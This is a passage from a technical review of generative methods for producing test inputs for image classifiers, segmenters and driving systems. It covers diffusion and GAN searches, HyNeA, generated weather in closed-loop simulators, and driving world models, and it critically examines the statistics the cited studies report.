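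Counting only usable failures, the diffusion model took about 12 minutes of computing per failure, and the GAN took less than a minute. But the diffusion model saves human effort, because people would have to discard only 10 of its 73 reported failures, compared with 55 of the GAN's 99. It was also quicker to set up. Adapting the ready-made Stable Diffusion to one ImageNet class took half an hour, whereas training the GAN for ImageNet took 15 days.

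### What random noise can't control

Weissl and colleagues argue that repeated mutation eventually produces noise that the generator can't handle. Fresh noise has a variance of 1, so the squares of its 16,384 numbers almost always add up to close to 16,384, and 99% of the time to less than about 16,800. Mutation adds variance, which raises the sum. Keeping each number within the normal range doesn't prevent this, because a list in which every number was 3 would meet that limit even though nothing like it appeared in the generator's training. The generator may then produce a broken picture, and the fitness score can even reward this, because a classifier is likely to get such a picture wrong.

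They calculate that the searches in their own experiments had a better than even chance of reaching such noise. But they treat $\delta$ as the variance of the added noise, while in Maryam and colleagues' formula it is the standard deviation, so the variance is the much smaller $\delta^2$. By that formula, even the large starting step would need more than 200 successive mutations to pass the 99% limit. Doubling the step is the greater danger, because after four stalled rounds in a row a single mutation would be enough to pass the limit.

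For GANs, one remedy is to pull the latent vector $w$ part of the way towards the average one, $\bar w$:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w)$$

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, found that people accepted 20 of 25 generated digits with $\psi=0.6$, compared with 11 of 25 without the pull toward the average. This method doesn't transfer directly to a diffusion model's starting noise, because the average of that noise is all zeros, and an all-zero input is as atypical for the generator as noise that is too strong.

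Random mutation also changes everything about a picture at once, which makes a failure hard to explain. *GIFTbench* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues), which presents the genetic search as a tool with a web interface, gives the example of four generated pizzas that an ImageNet classifier labelled as trifles. The paper suggests that the pizzas' colours and textures resemble those of a dessert with cream and red berries. That is plausible, but all four pizzas are shown from above, and without side views for comparison we can't tell whether the camera angle also matters. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, 2026) addresses this problem by changing one latent feature at a time and recording how the model's output responds.

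The genetic search accepts any wrong answer. Mimicry, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers, aims at the class that the classifier ranks second. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, built it on StyleGAN, whose latent vector has separate layers for overall shape, finer structure and colour. The program takes one latent vector from the original class, $w_0$, and one from the runner-up, $w_g$, and blends them layer by layer:

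$$w'=\kappa\,w_0+(1-\kappa)\,w_g$$

It searches for weights $\kappa$ that make the classifier's probabilities for the two classes nearly equal. A blend of two digits may be ambiguous, in which case near-equal probabilities are reasonable. On more complex pictures, the blend may look like neither class. People still recognised the original class in 47% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 19% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, they saw either of the two classes in only 25% of cases.

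Other tools don't rely on unchecked labels. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the search with a single step from one image's latent code towards that of an image from another class. They count a change in the classifier's answer as instability, not as a definite error. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGAN*, use a genetic algorithm to search a GAN for pictures on which two classifiers disagree. If such a picture has only one correct label, at least one of the classifiers must be wrong, but the tester still has to find out which.

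### Tuning a small network for every picture

HyNeA, which Weissl and colleagues introduced in 2026, generates an image and then adjusts the generation process, without changing the starting noise, until the model under test gets the image wrong. It attaches an auxiliary network to the diffusion model, as ControlNet does, but tunes this network separately for each test image and needs no paired examples.

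At each step, the generator draws the picture with the auxiliary network attached, and the model under test makes its prediction. That prediction, converted to the right shape, also serves as the control signal for the auxiliary network. The program then computes a loss and uses backpropagation to trace it through the model under test and all the denoising steps to the auxiliary network's weights, which it changes slightly. The original generator stays fixed. Like guided sampling, this requires access to the weights of the model under test. For a classifier, the loss is

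$$L=\lVert A-B\rVert_F+\Big(-\hat y_t+\log\sum_{c}e^{\hat y_c}\Big)$$

where $A$ is the first picture and $B$ the current one. The first term, the Frobenius distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, and it discourages large changes. The term in brackets is the cross-entropy. Here $\hat y_c$ is the classifier's raw score for class $c$ and $t$ is the chosen wrong class, so the term shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain of the wrong answer. The two terms have equal weight.

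For a yes-or-no attribute, such as whether a person wears glasses, binary cross-entropy replaces the term in brackets:

$$-\big[t\log\sigma(\hat y)+(1-t)\log(1-\sigma(\hat y))\big]$$

Now $t$ is the answer the tester wants to provoke, 1 or 0, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. For an object detector, the program averages the ordinary cross-entropy over the five most confident detections.

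The size of the adjustments follows a 2,500-step schedule, but the program stops as soon as the prediction changes. On average it needed 17 to 25 classifier evaluations on ImageNet, 30 on faces and 6 on road scenes. A search needs many more. Mimicry used about 2,500 per ImageNet picture, and Weissl and colleagues estimate that this would take around 19 minutes with a diffusion model in place of its GAN.

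### How many of HyNeA's failures are real

Weissl and colleagues tested HyNeA on ten ImageNet classes with three classifiers, on ten attributes from the celebrity-face dataset CelebA, and on five kinds of object in road scenes with the detector YOLOv8. They compared HyNeA with the diffusion version of GIFTbench and with Mimicry, which they modified to use HyNeA's loss terms. Ranges in the table cover the three ImageNet classifiers. The human ratings are for ImageNet only and use a scale from 0 to 1.

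| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed, ImageNet | 100% | 82–95% | 100% |
| Predictions changed, CelebA | 100% | 1% | 47% |
| Predictions changed, road scenes | 100% | Not tested | 72% |
| Seconds per ImageNet picture | 64–98 | 109–121 | 190–213 |
| Label preservation | 0.787 | 0.287 | 0.463 |
| Realism | 0.750 | 0.388 | 0.438 |

HyNeA's 100% is the share of pictures whose prediction changed, but for the faces the correct answer may have changed too. Weissl and colleagues describe HyNeA as making an attribute "appear or disappear". If it removes a person's glasses and the classifier stops reporting glasses, the classifier is right. The road scenes raise the same problem, since a detector should stop reporting a car that is no longer there. Nobody rated whether the pictures in either set kept their original labels, so the number of true failures is unknown.

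On ImageNet, the label preservation of 0.787 means about a fifth of HyNeA's reported failures are doubtful, and both other tools scored lower. But the ratings come from only 20 people, who often disagreed. Each person saw one of two batches, each with ten pictures from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and two from GIFTbench, which supports only the classes pizza and teddy bear. GIFTbench's scores therefore depend on four pictures. In Maryam and colleagues' own study, about two-thirds of the diffusion model's failures for these two classes were usable.

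Raters also had to say whether a picture showed, for example, a tiger shark. Three of the ten classes are sharks and two are rays. In every ImageNet failure that HyNeA found, the classifier picked the class it had originally ranked second, which for a tiger shark may well be another shark. If HyNeA had turned one species into the other, many raters wouldn't have noticed.

HyNeA's results also depend on the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Very low rates took up to 20 minutes per picture and brought little improvement, while high rates were faster but visibly damaged the image. Across the settings tried on ImageNet, FID closely followed people's realism ratings (rank correlation 0.82). Weissl and colleagues therefore used FID to choose the learning rates for faces and road scenes, where they had no ratings. This helps to avoid damaged pictures, but FID can't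 detect whether a car has disappeared from a road scene.

Even when the label is correct, the cause of a failure can remain unclear. HyNeA's loss favours small pixel changes that produce a wrong answer, as a classic adversarial attack does. HyNeA changes ImageNet pictures more than such an attack would allow, with an average structural similarity to the original of 0.74 to 0.78, where 1 means identical. But a visible change can still contain a fragile pattern that fools only one classifier. AdvDiff's guidance seemed almost perfect until Collins and colleagues tested its images on other classifiers. Weissl and colleagues report no such test for HyNeA.

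## How are weather, light and surroundings changed to test driving systems?

HyNeA altered road images one at a time and stopped as soon as the detector's answer changed. When a car is moving, its steering affects the next camera image. If it steers slightly too far left, the next image is taken from further left, and the driving system has to handle that image too. Testers use generated weather and scenery both to score the system on separate images and to test it as the car keeps driving, and the two kinds of test can give different results.

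### Single frames and closed loops

A single-frame test, which engineers also call offline or open-loop, uses a recorded drive. The tester edits each image, runs the driving system on it and compares the steering command with the one for the unedited image. The next image in the recording is the same whatever the command was. In a closed-loop test, the command moves the car. Let $s_t$ be the car's position, direction and speed at step $t$, $R$ the camera, $g$ the generator's edit and $f$ the driving system. Then

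$$s_{t+1}=F\big(s_t,\;f(g(R(s_t)))\big)$$

where $F$ stands for the physics of the car. An error at one step affects every later image. A small but constant pull to one side can take the car off the road, while the system may make up for one large error at the next step. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives this build-up of minor errors as one of three reasons why offline results differ from results on the road.

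In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) compared offline tests with live driving in a Volkswagen on a 450-metre public street. They distorted camera images and laser scans with formulas, not a generative model, first in a recording and then live while the car drove at 20 km/h. For the camera-based system, the offline steering error had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failures on the street, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A filter that keeps only fine detail hardly changed the steering offline, but the live drive with the filter at full strength ended in a collision after 96% of the route. Simulated raindrops caused an average offline error eight times as large, but the car still completed the route.

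None of the five worst settings offline was among the five worst on the street. This is weak evidence against offline testing, because the car evidently drove each setting once, so many settings tied for worst and the choice of five was arbitrary. The four camera distortions with the largest average offline errors all caused failures at their three highest strengths. An offline test can therefore identify the most severe distortions, but it is a poor guide to the milder ones.

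### Repainting what a simulator shows

Baresi and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in the Udacity simulator, a driving program with closed tracks. They tested four lane-keeping systems that steer from a single camera: three convolutional networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) and a vision transformer. At each step, the simulator draws the view from the car, a generator alters that image, and the driving system steers using the altered image. The simulator then applies the command to its own world, which the generator doesn't change. Unlike a generator that makes the whole video, the simulator stores the exact position of the road, so it can record when the car leaves its lane without anyone looking at an image.

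If an edit changes the road's course, a system that correctly follows the new course will drive off the simulator's track. Baresi and colleagues compared three editing methods. In instruction editing with InstructPix2Pix, only the weight given to the input image protects the road. They set this weight to 2 and the instruction's weight to 10. Inpainting leaves the road unchanged. Inpainting with refinement then adds noise to the whole picture, at a level of 50%, so the road's shape depends on the edge map.

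After each edit, a segmentation network marks the road in the original and edited images, and the program scores how well the two areas match, from 0 to 1. It discards any image that scores below 0.9 and generates another. Baresi and colleagues chose this limit after comparing 150 simulator images of straight roads, left bends and right bends. They set it high to keep out bad images, even though this also rejects some good ones.

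Diffusion is too slow for a long drive. One image took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds, which lengthened a run of 2,000 steps from 15.7 minutes to between 53 and 77. Consecutive frames could also look quite different. Baresi and colleagues solved both problems by distillation, in which a small, fast network is trained to imitate a large, slow one. They used a CycleGAN, a GAN that translates one kind of picture into another and back, as the fast network. They trained one for each condition and editing method, using 2,000 pairs of simulator images and edited images. Each CycleGAN takes 12 milliseconds per image, and a run takes 16 minutes.

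### Where the 600 failures came from

Baresi and colleagues began with 52 conditions, including seasons, times of day and cities. They chose nine by how much the edited images differed from the driving systems' training images. Sunny, summer and afternoon were close to the training images; autumn, desert and winter were further, and dust storm, forest and night were the furthest. They tested four driving systems under the nine conditions with three editing methods, and in these 108 simulations the cars left their lane or hit something 600 times.

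The paper lists the failures by driving system. Adding them up by editing method gives a different picture:

| Editing method | Images the road check rejected | Failures, close conditions | Failures, middle conditions | Failures, distant conditions | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 48% | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | Under 1% | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

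More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction editing. People also rated its images the least realistic of the three methods, and the road check rejected almost half of them. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may have misled the driving systems. Instruction editing also made much larger changes. For the distant conditions, its images were more than twice as far from the training images as those of the other two methods, by the measure used to sort the conditions. The same condition, such as night, was therefore a different test with each method.

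The extra failures with instruction editing came almost entirely from the three convolutional systems, which failed 362 times with that method, 64 times with inpainting and 46 times with refinement. The vision transformer failed 49, 33 and 46 times, respectively. If the forests and dust storms themselves were causing the difficulty, the editing method should matter less than this.

Baresi and colleagues report 20 times as many failures in the generated conditions as in the simulator's own conditions, which include night, rain, snow and fog. The counts were 600 and 31, a ratio of about 19. This ratio would measure how much harder the generated conditions are only if both counts came from the same number of runs. The generated conditions had 108 runs, but the paper doesn't say how many the simulator's conditions had. If each system drove once in each of four simulator conditions, there would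 be 16 runs with about 1.9 failures each, compared with 5.6 per run for the generated conditions, so the factor would be about three. For the two inpainting methods, which had 2.6 failures per run, it would be about 1.4.

The generated images exposed failures on stretches of track where the simulator's own conditions had caused none. Retraining provided some further evidence that the images are relevant. After 50 more rounds of training on both original and generated images, the systems failed 35% less often on average in the simulator's own conditions. Baresi and colleagues report no comparison with systems trained for 50 more rounds on the original images alone, so the extra training may account for part of the gain.

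### How often a wrong road gets through

To test the road check, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of images, each an original and its edited version, and asked whether the road was the same in both. The check had accepted half of the pairs and rejected the rest. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 of the 108 pairs.

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
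|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

The paper reports the check's error as 3%, or 3 of all 87 pairs. But in 64 of those pairs the road hadn't changed, so the check could not have accepted a wrong road. Of the 23 images that did show a different road, it accepted 3, or 13%. The share of wrong roads among accepted images matters more to a tester, and that is 3 of 51, or 6%. With so few images, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The check also rejected a quarter of the good images, but that only wastes time.

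The participants failed to agree on 21 pairs. The check had rejected 18 of these doubtful cases, which is evidence in its favour.

A 6% rate matters more in a closed loop than in a single-frame test. At that rate, about 120 of the 2,000 images in a run would show a wrong road, and if these cluster at one bend, they could take the car off the track. It is uncertain whether the rate applies to the 108 simulations, because the survey used images from the diffusion models. Baresi and colleagues put the added simulation time at 2%, so the simulations evidently used the fast networks, whose images no survey covered.

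### Why snow and rain were left out

The 52 conditions include fog, smoke and lightning but not snow or rain. Baresi and colleagues excluded both because a slippery road can call for a different steering command even if its shape is the same. The highest speed at which a car can take a bend of radius $r$ is

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu g r}$$

where $\mu$ is the grip between tyre and road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If snow cuts the grip to a quarter, the safe speed halves. The edit changes only the picture, however, and the simulator goes on computing the grip of a dry road. A car that drove through a painted blizzard at full speed would pass the test, although it would have slid off a real road.

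The nine conditions still included "winter", and a generator prompted for winter may well add snow. The comparison set kept the simulator's own snow and rain.

### Red lights in a simulated city

Lane-keeping on an empty track is a simple task, so Baresi and colleagues added a preliminary trial in CARLA, a more detailed simulator with traffic and pedestrians. They tested InterFuser, which uses three cameras and a laser scanner. Inpainting now had to preserve pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights as well as the road, and the check applied the 0.9 limit to each. The fast network took 82 milliseconds for the three views.

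In ten scenarios with unedited images, InterFuser had no infractions or collisions. With edited images, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. However, the edited tests covered nine conditions and the original tests only one. If InterFuser drove each scenario once per condition, there were 90 edited runs and ten original ones. If the edits made no difference, all three collisions would still fall in the edited runs 73% of the time, so they are little evidence that the edits had an effect. All 25 red-light infractions would fall there about 7% of the time, so they suggest an effect more strongly.

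Another weakness is that the check compares the area a traffic light covers, not which lamp is lit. If the fast network dimmed a red lamp or changed its colour, the image would still pass, and InterFuser would have had no red light to stop for. Baresi and colleagues report no human check of the CARLA images.

### Weather from formulas

Some weather needs no generator. *FogDrive* (2026), a collection of about 133,000 simulated frames in clear air and three calibrated densities of fog, uses Koschmieder's law. If $J$ is the colour of a pixel in clear air, $d$ the distance to the object and $A$ the colour of the fog, the foggy pixel is

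$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,\big(1-e^{-\beta d}\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the density of the fog. At 0.03 per metre, a car 100 metres away keeps 5% of its contrast and one 20 metres away keeps 55%. Nothing in the picture moves, and the tester can repeat the same scene with slightly thicker fog.

In *A-BDD*, Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024) applied rules of this kind to 1,820 daytime photographs from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images. They estimated distances with a depth network and used the existing segmentation labels to find the sky and the road. Seven effects at five strengths gave 63,700 images. For rain, the program can draw streaks, add reflections and puddles to the road, put drops on the lens and turn the sky grey. Each edited image keeps the original's labels, because most of the effects don't alter or hide objects much. Dense fog is an exception, since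 it can hide a distant car that is still labelled.

Assion and colleagues argue that learned style transfer can look more realistic but doesn't let testers set the strength of an effect, and that someone has to check the images for missing objects. Formulas also have limits. A-BDD has no snow, and a classifier trained on real weather photographs labelled 46% of its lightest mixed rain images as fog and only about 10% as rain. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), a collection of drone images, uses a depth-based formula for fog but rejects formulas for rain and night, because the appearance of both depends on lamps, reflections and materials. It also rejects diffusion models, which often change the structure of the scene so that the labels no longer fit.

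Newer image editors have reopened the choice between generative models and rule-based programs. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) compares editors from OpenAI, Google and others with rule-based programs for fog, rain, snow and night, using a jury of vision-language models to rate realism.

### Segmenters and detectors in generated weather

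Road friction doesn't matter when the model under test only has to recognise things, because snow doesn't change whether something is a pedestrian. These tests use single frames, and many of them test segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or car. If the generator moves or removes an object, part of the label becomes wrong.

In *DILLEMA* (2025), Baresi, Hu and colleagues built a pipeline much like LANCE's. The main difference is that ControlNet generates the new image from the changed caption and the edges of the original, so no inversion is needed. They made 10,000 test images from SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset, and tested a segmentation model on them. The share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 99% to 90% for roads, from 97% to 87% for vehicles, from 72% to 38% for pedestrians and from 97% to 38% for pavements.

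People checked 100 of the images. They agreed that the road remained in 98.9% of cases and the vehicles in all of them, but pedestrians remained in only 11 of the 13 images on which they agreed. If the same share of pedestrians were missing from the full set, that would account for about 11 of the 34 points lost. Nobody checked the pavements, where the drop was largest. The model labelled 27% of pavement pixels as road, and in some images it may have been right, because an edge map shows the line of a kerb but not what lies on either side of it.

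*DILLEMA* also covers ImageNet, but its human checks contradict each other. In a random sample of 300 generated images, 99.7% still showed their class, but among 100 that the classifier ResNet-18 got wrong, only 82.7% did. ResNet-18 got 53% of all the generated images wrong, so the second check implies that at least 9% of all generated images had lost their class. That would be about 27 images in a sample of 300, but the first check found only one. The claim of 15 times more errors than on the original images is also doubtful, because it relies on an error rate of only 2.55% for ResNet-50 on the originals. Mofayezi and Medghalchi measured 26.7% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

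Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024), in *Cityscape-Adverse*, used an instruction editor called CosXLEdit to edit the 500 validation photographs of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities. People then removed images that looked wrong or whose layout had changed. In some foggy images, parts of a person had disappeared into the fog, and in some spring images a flower garden had replaced the road. Six segmentation models labelled the remaining images and were scored by mean intersection over union. For each class, this measure divides the number of pixels shared by the prediction and the label by the number that either covers, then averages the results across classes. The models averaged 78.8 out of 100 on the original photographs.

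| Condition | Images kept, of 500 | Points lost, convolutional models | Points lost, transformers | Points lost, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 488 | 52.1 | 21.8 | 37.0 |
| Sunny | 500 | 28.4 | 18.0 | 23.2 |
| Night | 500 | 22.8 | 11.4 | 17.1 |
| Autumn | 466 | 22.5 | 8.8 | 15.6 |
| Rain | 495 | 14.5 | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Dawn | 500 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| Fog | 478 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Spring | 493 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 7.2 |

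The second row is surprising because "sunny" edits hurt the models more than night edits did, even though the models had trained on Cityscapes, which consists mostly of fair-weather photographs. Hard shadows may explain some of this, but a 23-point drop for a bright day suggests that much of the loss in the other rows could also come from the way the editor redraws a picture. Suryanto and colleagues report no reconstruction control like LANCE's, so the effect of the editing alone is unknown. The human filter wouldn't have caught slight shifts in objects' outlines, which could lower the score because it counts every pixel.

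Several studies from 2025 use generated weather to train detectors rather than test them. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) set the instruction weight between 1.25 and 2, far below the 10 that Baresi and colleagues used with the same editor. They still had to manually remove images with missing objects. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro and Showgan (2025) blend each generated image with its original to limit such errors.

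In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) use generated images only for testing. They trained CycleGAN-Turbo, an image translator built on a fast diffusion model, on real day and night photographs from BDD100K, after finding that general image editors with hand-written prompts worked very poorly. The photographs need no object labels and don't have to show the same places, but the tester must already have some taken in the condition that the test data lacks.

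They then compared a detector trained on daytime images with one trained on both day and night images. On a test set of 1,000 daytime images and only 100 night images, the day-only detector scored slightly higher, at 0.467 to 0.462. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and here counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. After they added generated night images to the test set, the detector trained on day and night scored higher, at 0.417 to 0.403. Adding real night images also put it ahead.

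| Test images | Detector trained on day | Detector trained on day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Real day | 0.526 | 0.517 |
| Real night | 0.354 | 0.411 |
| Day turned into night | 0.372 | 0.411 |
| Day turned into night by the wrong generator | 0.366 | 0.409 |

The last row is a control that used a second generator, which Hashemi and colleagues had trained on wildlife-camera pictures. Night pictures from those cameras are mostly grey infrared images, so this generator gave the streets the wrong kind of night, but the detectors' scores hardly changed. Because this cruder change also produced a close match with real night, the match is weak evidence that the generated streets resemble real ones. The choice of generator mattered a great deal for the wildlife photographs. A classifier trained on daytime pictures to tell whether an animal is present had an F1 score, which combines missed animals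 and false alarms, of 0.073 on real night pictures. It scored 0.100 with the wildlife generator and 0.282 with the other generator.

For rain and snow, the generator often did little more than darken the sky and the overall tone of the scene. Hashemi and colleagues used statistical measures to compare these images with real ones, but did not report detector scores for them.

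## Can generated driving video replace road footage or a simulator?

Hashemi and colleagues turned single street images into night scenes, which is enough to test a detector that processes one frame at a time. Many driving systems also use earlier frames, several cameras and a laser scanner, and their own steering and braking change what their sensors record next. Several companies now generate video of whole drives for such systems. There is good evidence that this video helps train detectors, but little published evidence that a driving system behaves in it as it would on the road.

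### What video adds to an edited frame

In a generated video, objects have to look and move consistently from frame to frame. At 30 frames per second, a parked car that shifts by ten centimetres between two frames appears to move at 3 metres per second, and a system that tracks objects may brake for it. Baresi and colleagues ran into this problem when they edited frames one by one. A video diffusion model reduces it by denoising all the frames of a clip together, so each frame can depend on the others.

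Generated data for different sensors also has to agree. Waymo's driverless taxis carry both cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company writes that cameras "aren't enough". If a generator draws a pedestrian in the camera image but leaves the lidar scan empty at that spot, the driving system receives contradictory data that real sensors would rarely produce.

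Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, describe how NVIDIA generates both kinds of data. They store a lidar scan as a range map, a picture whose pixel values are distances. For a point at position $(x,y,z)$ relative to the scanner, the distance and the two angles that determine its pixel are

$$r=\sqrt{x^2+y^2+z^2},\qquad \phi=\operatorname{arctan2}(y,x),\qquad \theta=\arcsin(z/r)$$

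These formulas assume that the scanner measures every point at the same moment and from the same place, but one sweep takes about 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres. Ignoring this and the exact angles of the 128 laser beams leaves false pixels in the map, so Ren and colleagues work out when the scanner measured each point and correct for the car's movement. Their generator also learned to leave more gaps in its scans when the prompt mentions rain, because wet surfaces return fewer laser pulses.

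A closed-loop test also needs video that responds to the car. The view must shift when the car steers, and other drivers should react to what it does. A recorded drive can't do either. If the car under test brakes earlier than the recording car did, the vehicle behind still moves as it did that day and can drive into it. The test then reports a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

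### Redrawing a scene whose layout is known

Some generators take the layout and movement of a scene from another source and supply only its appearance. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer, for example, adds ControlNets to a general video model so that a tester can fix the layout.

For the driving version, Ren and colleagues start from a detailed road map and the three-dimensional boxes that mark vehicles and other moving objects in a recorded drive. A program renders these as a simple animation that shows every lane line, traffic light and box where the car's camera would see it. The generator turns this animation into realistic video, and the boxes serve as the video's labels. A language model rewrites the caption for seven conditions: morning, golden hour, night, sun, rain, snow and fog. Each clip has 121 frames and lasts four seconds. Another model extends the first 57 frames from the front camera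 to all six cameras.

The labels are accurate only where the video matches the animation. One sample caption for fog describes parked cars with "their outlines barely visible", but their boxes stay in the labels however thick the fog becomes. The snow caption has cars "driving cautiously", but the animation fixes their speed, and the original caption describes the same street without snow. Another prompt describes a moose crossing the road. Unless the moose replaces an object that already has a box, a detector that correctly reports it would be marked wrong. A vision-language model screens the clips for faults such as vanishing objects and distorted shapes, and rejected 3% of them, but its instructions don't include comparing the video with the labels.

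Ren and colleagues trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, then added either 2,000 generated clips or 2,000 copies of real ones that a standard program had altered with pixel formulas for rain, fog and night. The table gives the detector's F1 score (1 is perfect) on real test footage.

| Test footage | Real clips only | With pixel formulas | With generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
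| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.506 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.558 | 0.581 |

Generated video helped most in every row, but the pixel formulas gave between a third and just over half of that gain with far less computation. More generated video wasn't always better. On Waymo's public dataset, an object detector scored 0.446 with real clips alone, 0.459 with half as many generated clips as real ones, and 0.439 with equal numbers. With six cameras, the score fell by a similarly small amount. The generated clips may therefore differ from real footage in a way that starts to matter when there are many of them.

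The strongest evidence for replacing road footage comes from another experiment, in which a detector trained on 1,000 real clips gained 14.5 points when generated video was added. That was about as much as it would have gained from 9.3 times as many real clips. However, the generated clips used maps and boxes from other drives that NVIDIA had already recorded and labelled, and the generator was trained on about 20,000 hours of the company's driving video. The method makes existing footage more useful, but it still requires recorded drives.

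These results are also only indirect evidence that generated video works for testing. An unrealistic clip can still be useful for training a detector, but a test clip has to cause the same errors as the real scene would. Four-second clips are also too short to cover much of a drive. The generator denoises all 121 frames together, so it needs the car's whole path in advance, and the driving system can't influence the video while it runs.

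### Predicting what happens next

A world model, in the sense used here, generates the next moment of a drive from the moments before it and the car's action. If $o_t$ is what the sensors show at step $t$, $f$ the driving system and $c$ a description such as "heavy rain", then

$$o_{t+1}\sim W\big(o_1,\dots,o_t,\;f(o_t),\;c\big)$$

The learned model $W$ replaces the physics, the camera and the image editor of a closed-loop simulator, so it has to learn from video how far a car travels while braking and what happens when two cars collide.

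GAIA-1, from the British company Wayve, is an early example. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that GAIA-1 converts a scene into tokens (compact codes for pieces of the picture) and uses a transformer to predict later tokens one at a time. A diffusion model then turns the tokens back into video. Text and driving actions guide the prediction. According to *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026), GAIA-1's successor, *GAIA-2* (2025), added scenes from more countries, simultaneous views from several cameras, closer control, and support for different types of vehicle.

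Sources disagree about what these models are good for. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the GAIA models as a way to validate driving systems. *World Models* (2026) treats it as an open question how much realistic video improves a system's planning rather than merely supplying extra training data.

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model that it uses in simulation. It builds on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos, and was trained further to produce lidar scans as well as camera images. Engineers can give it driving commands, for example to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. With text, they can change the weather or the time of day, or create an entire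 scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture.

Many simulators rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions. Waymo objects that the picture breaks down if the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because no camera recorded what it would see there. A generative model can fill in the missing parts, but only by guessing. Waymo also notes that quality is harder to keep stable in long simulations, and it has built a more efficient version of its model for them. When a model predicts each moment from the previous one, small errors carry into the next prediction.

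Waymo says its cars drive billions of miles in virtual worlds, but it doesn't say how many of those miles use this model. The announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often a Waymo car would make the same decision in a generated drive as in the real one.

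具身研习社's *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese trade column, reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis in May because some couldn't avoid flooded stretches of road. In June it recalled 3,871 because some might drive into closed construction zones on motorways. The column argues that these failures aren't simply a defect of world models, since a car may have missed the sign or may have seen it and given priority to another hazard. Waymo could already generate convincing floods in February, but it isn't known whether it had tested these cars on them.

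Newer systems focus on interaction. In November 2026, Joshi (2026) presented NVIDIA's latest models in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*, and Dobler (2026) described in *BirdDreams* a world model from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST in which surrounding traffic reacts to the car's manoeuvres. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reports in *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026) that driverless cars can cover 100,000 kilometres a day in an AI-built virtual city, where cars brake suddenly and pedestrians step out from behind obstacles.

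### Collisions that a model invents or hides

The main objection to learned physics is that the model can get the outcome of a dangerous moment wrong. A car travelling at speed $v$ that slows at a constant rate $a$ stops after

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A world model that gets braking distances wrong can produce false collisions and miss real ones. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 14 metres to stop when braking hard at 7 m/s². Everyday driving contains far more gentle braking than emergency stops, so a model trained mainly on it might slow the car at only 4 m/s². The car would then need 24 metres and would hit an obstacle 20 metres away that a real car would have avoided. On a snowy road where tyres allow only 2 m/s², a real car needs 48 metres and would hit the same obstacle, but a model that stopped it in 14 metres, as on a dry road, would show no collision.

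Errors in the picture can have the same effect. Disappearing objects come first in the list of faults that Ren and colleagues gave their filter. The test records a safe drive if a pedestrian disappears just before the car reaches them, and a crash that no driver could have prevented if a truck appears from nowhere in the car's lane. These errors are also hard to count, because a purely predictive model needn't keep any record of where each car is. A person or another learned model has to judge from the video whether two vehicles touched.

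One partial remedy is to predict the space around the car instead of a picture of it. OccWorld, which *World Models* also covers, predicts which parts of that space will be occupied and how the car will move. A program can then check for overlaps directly, although the movement still comes from learned physics.

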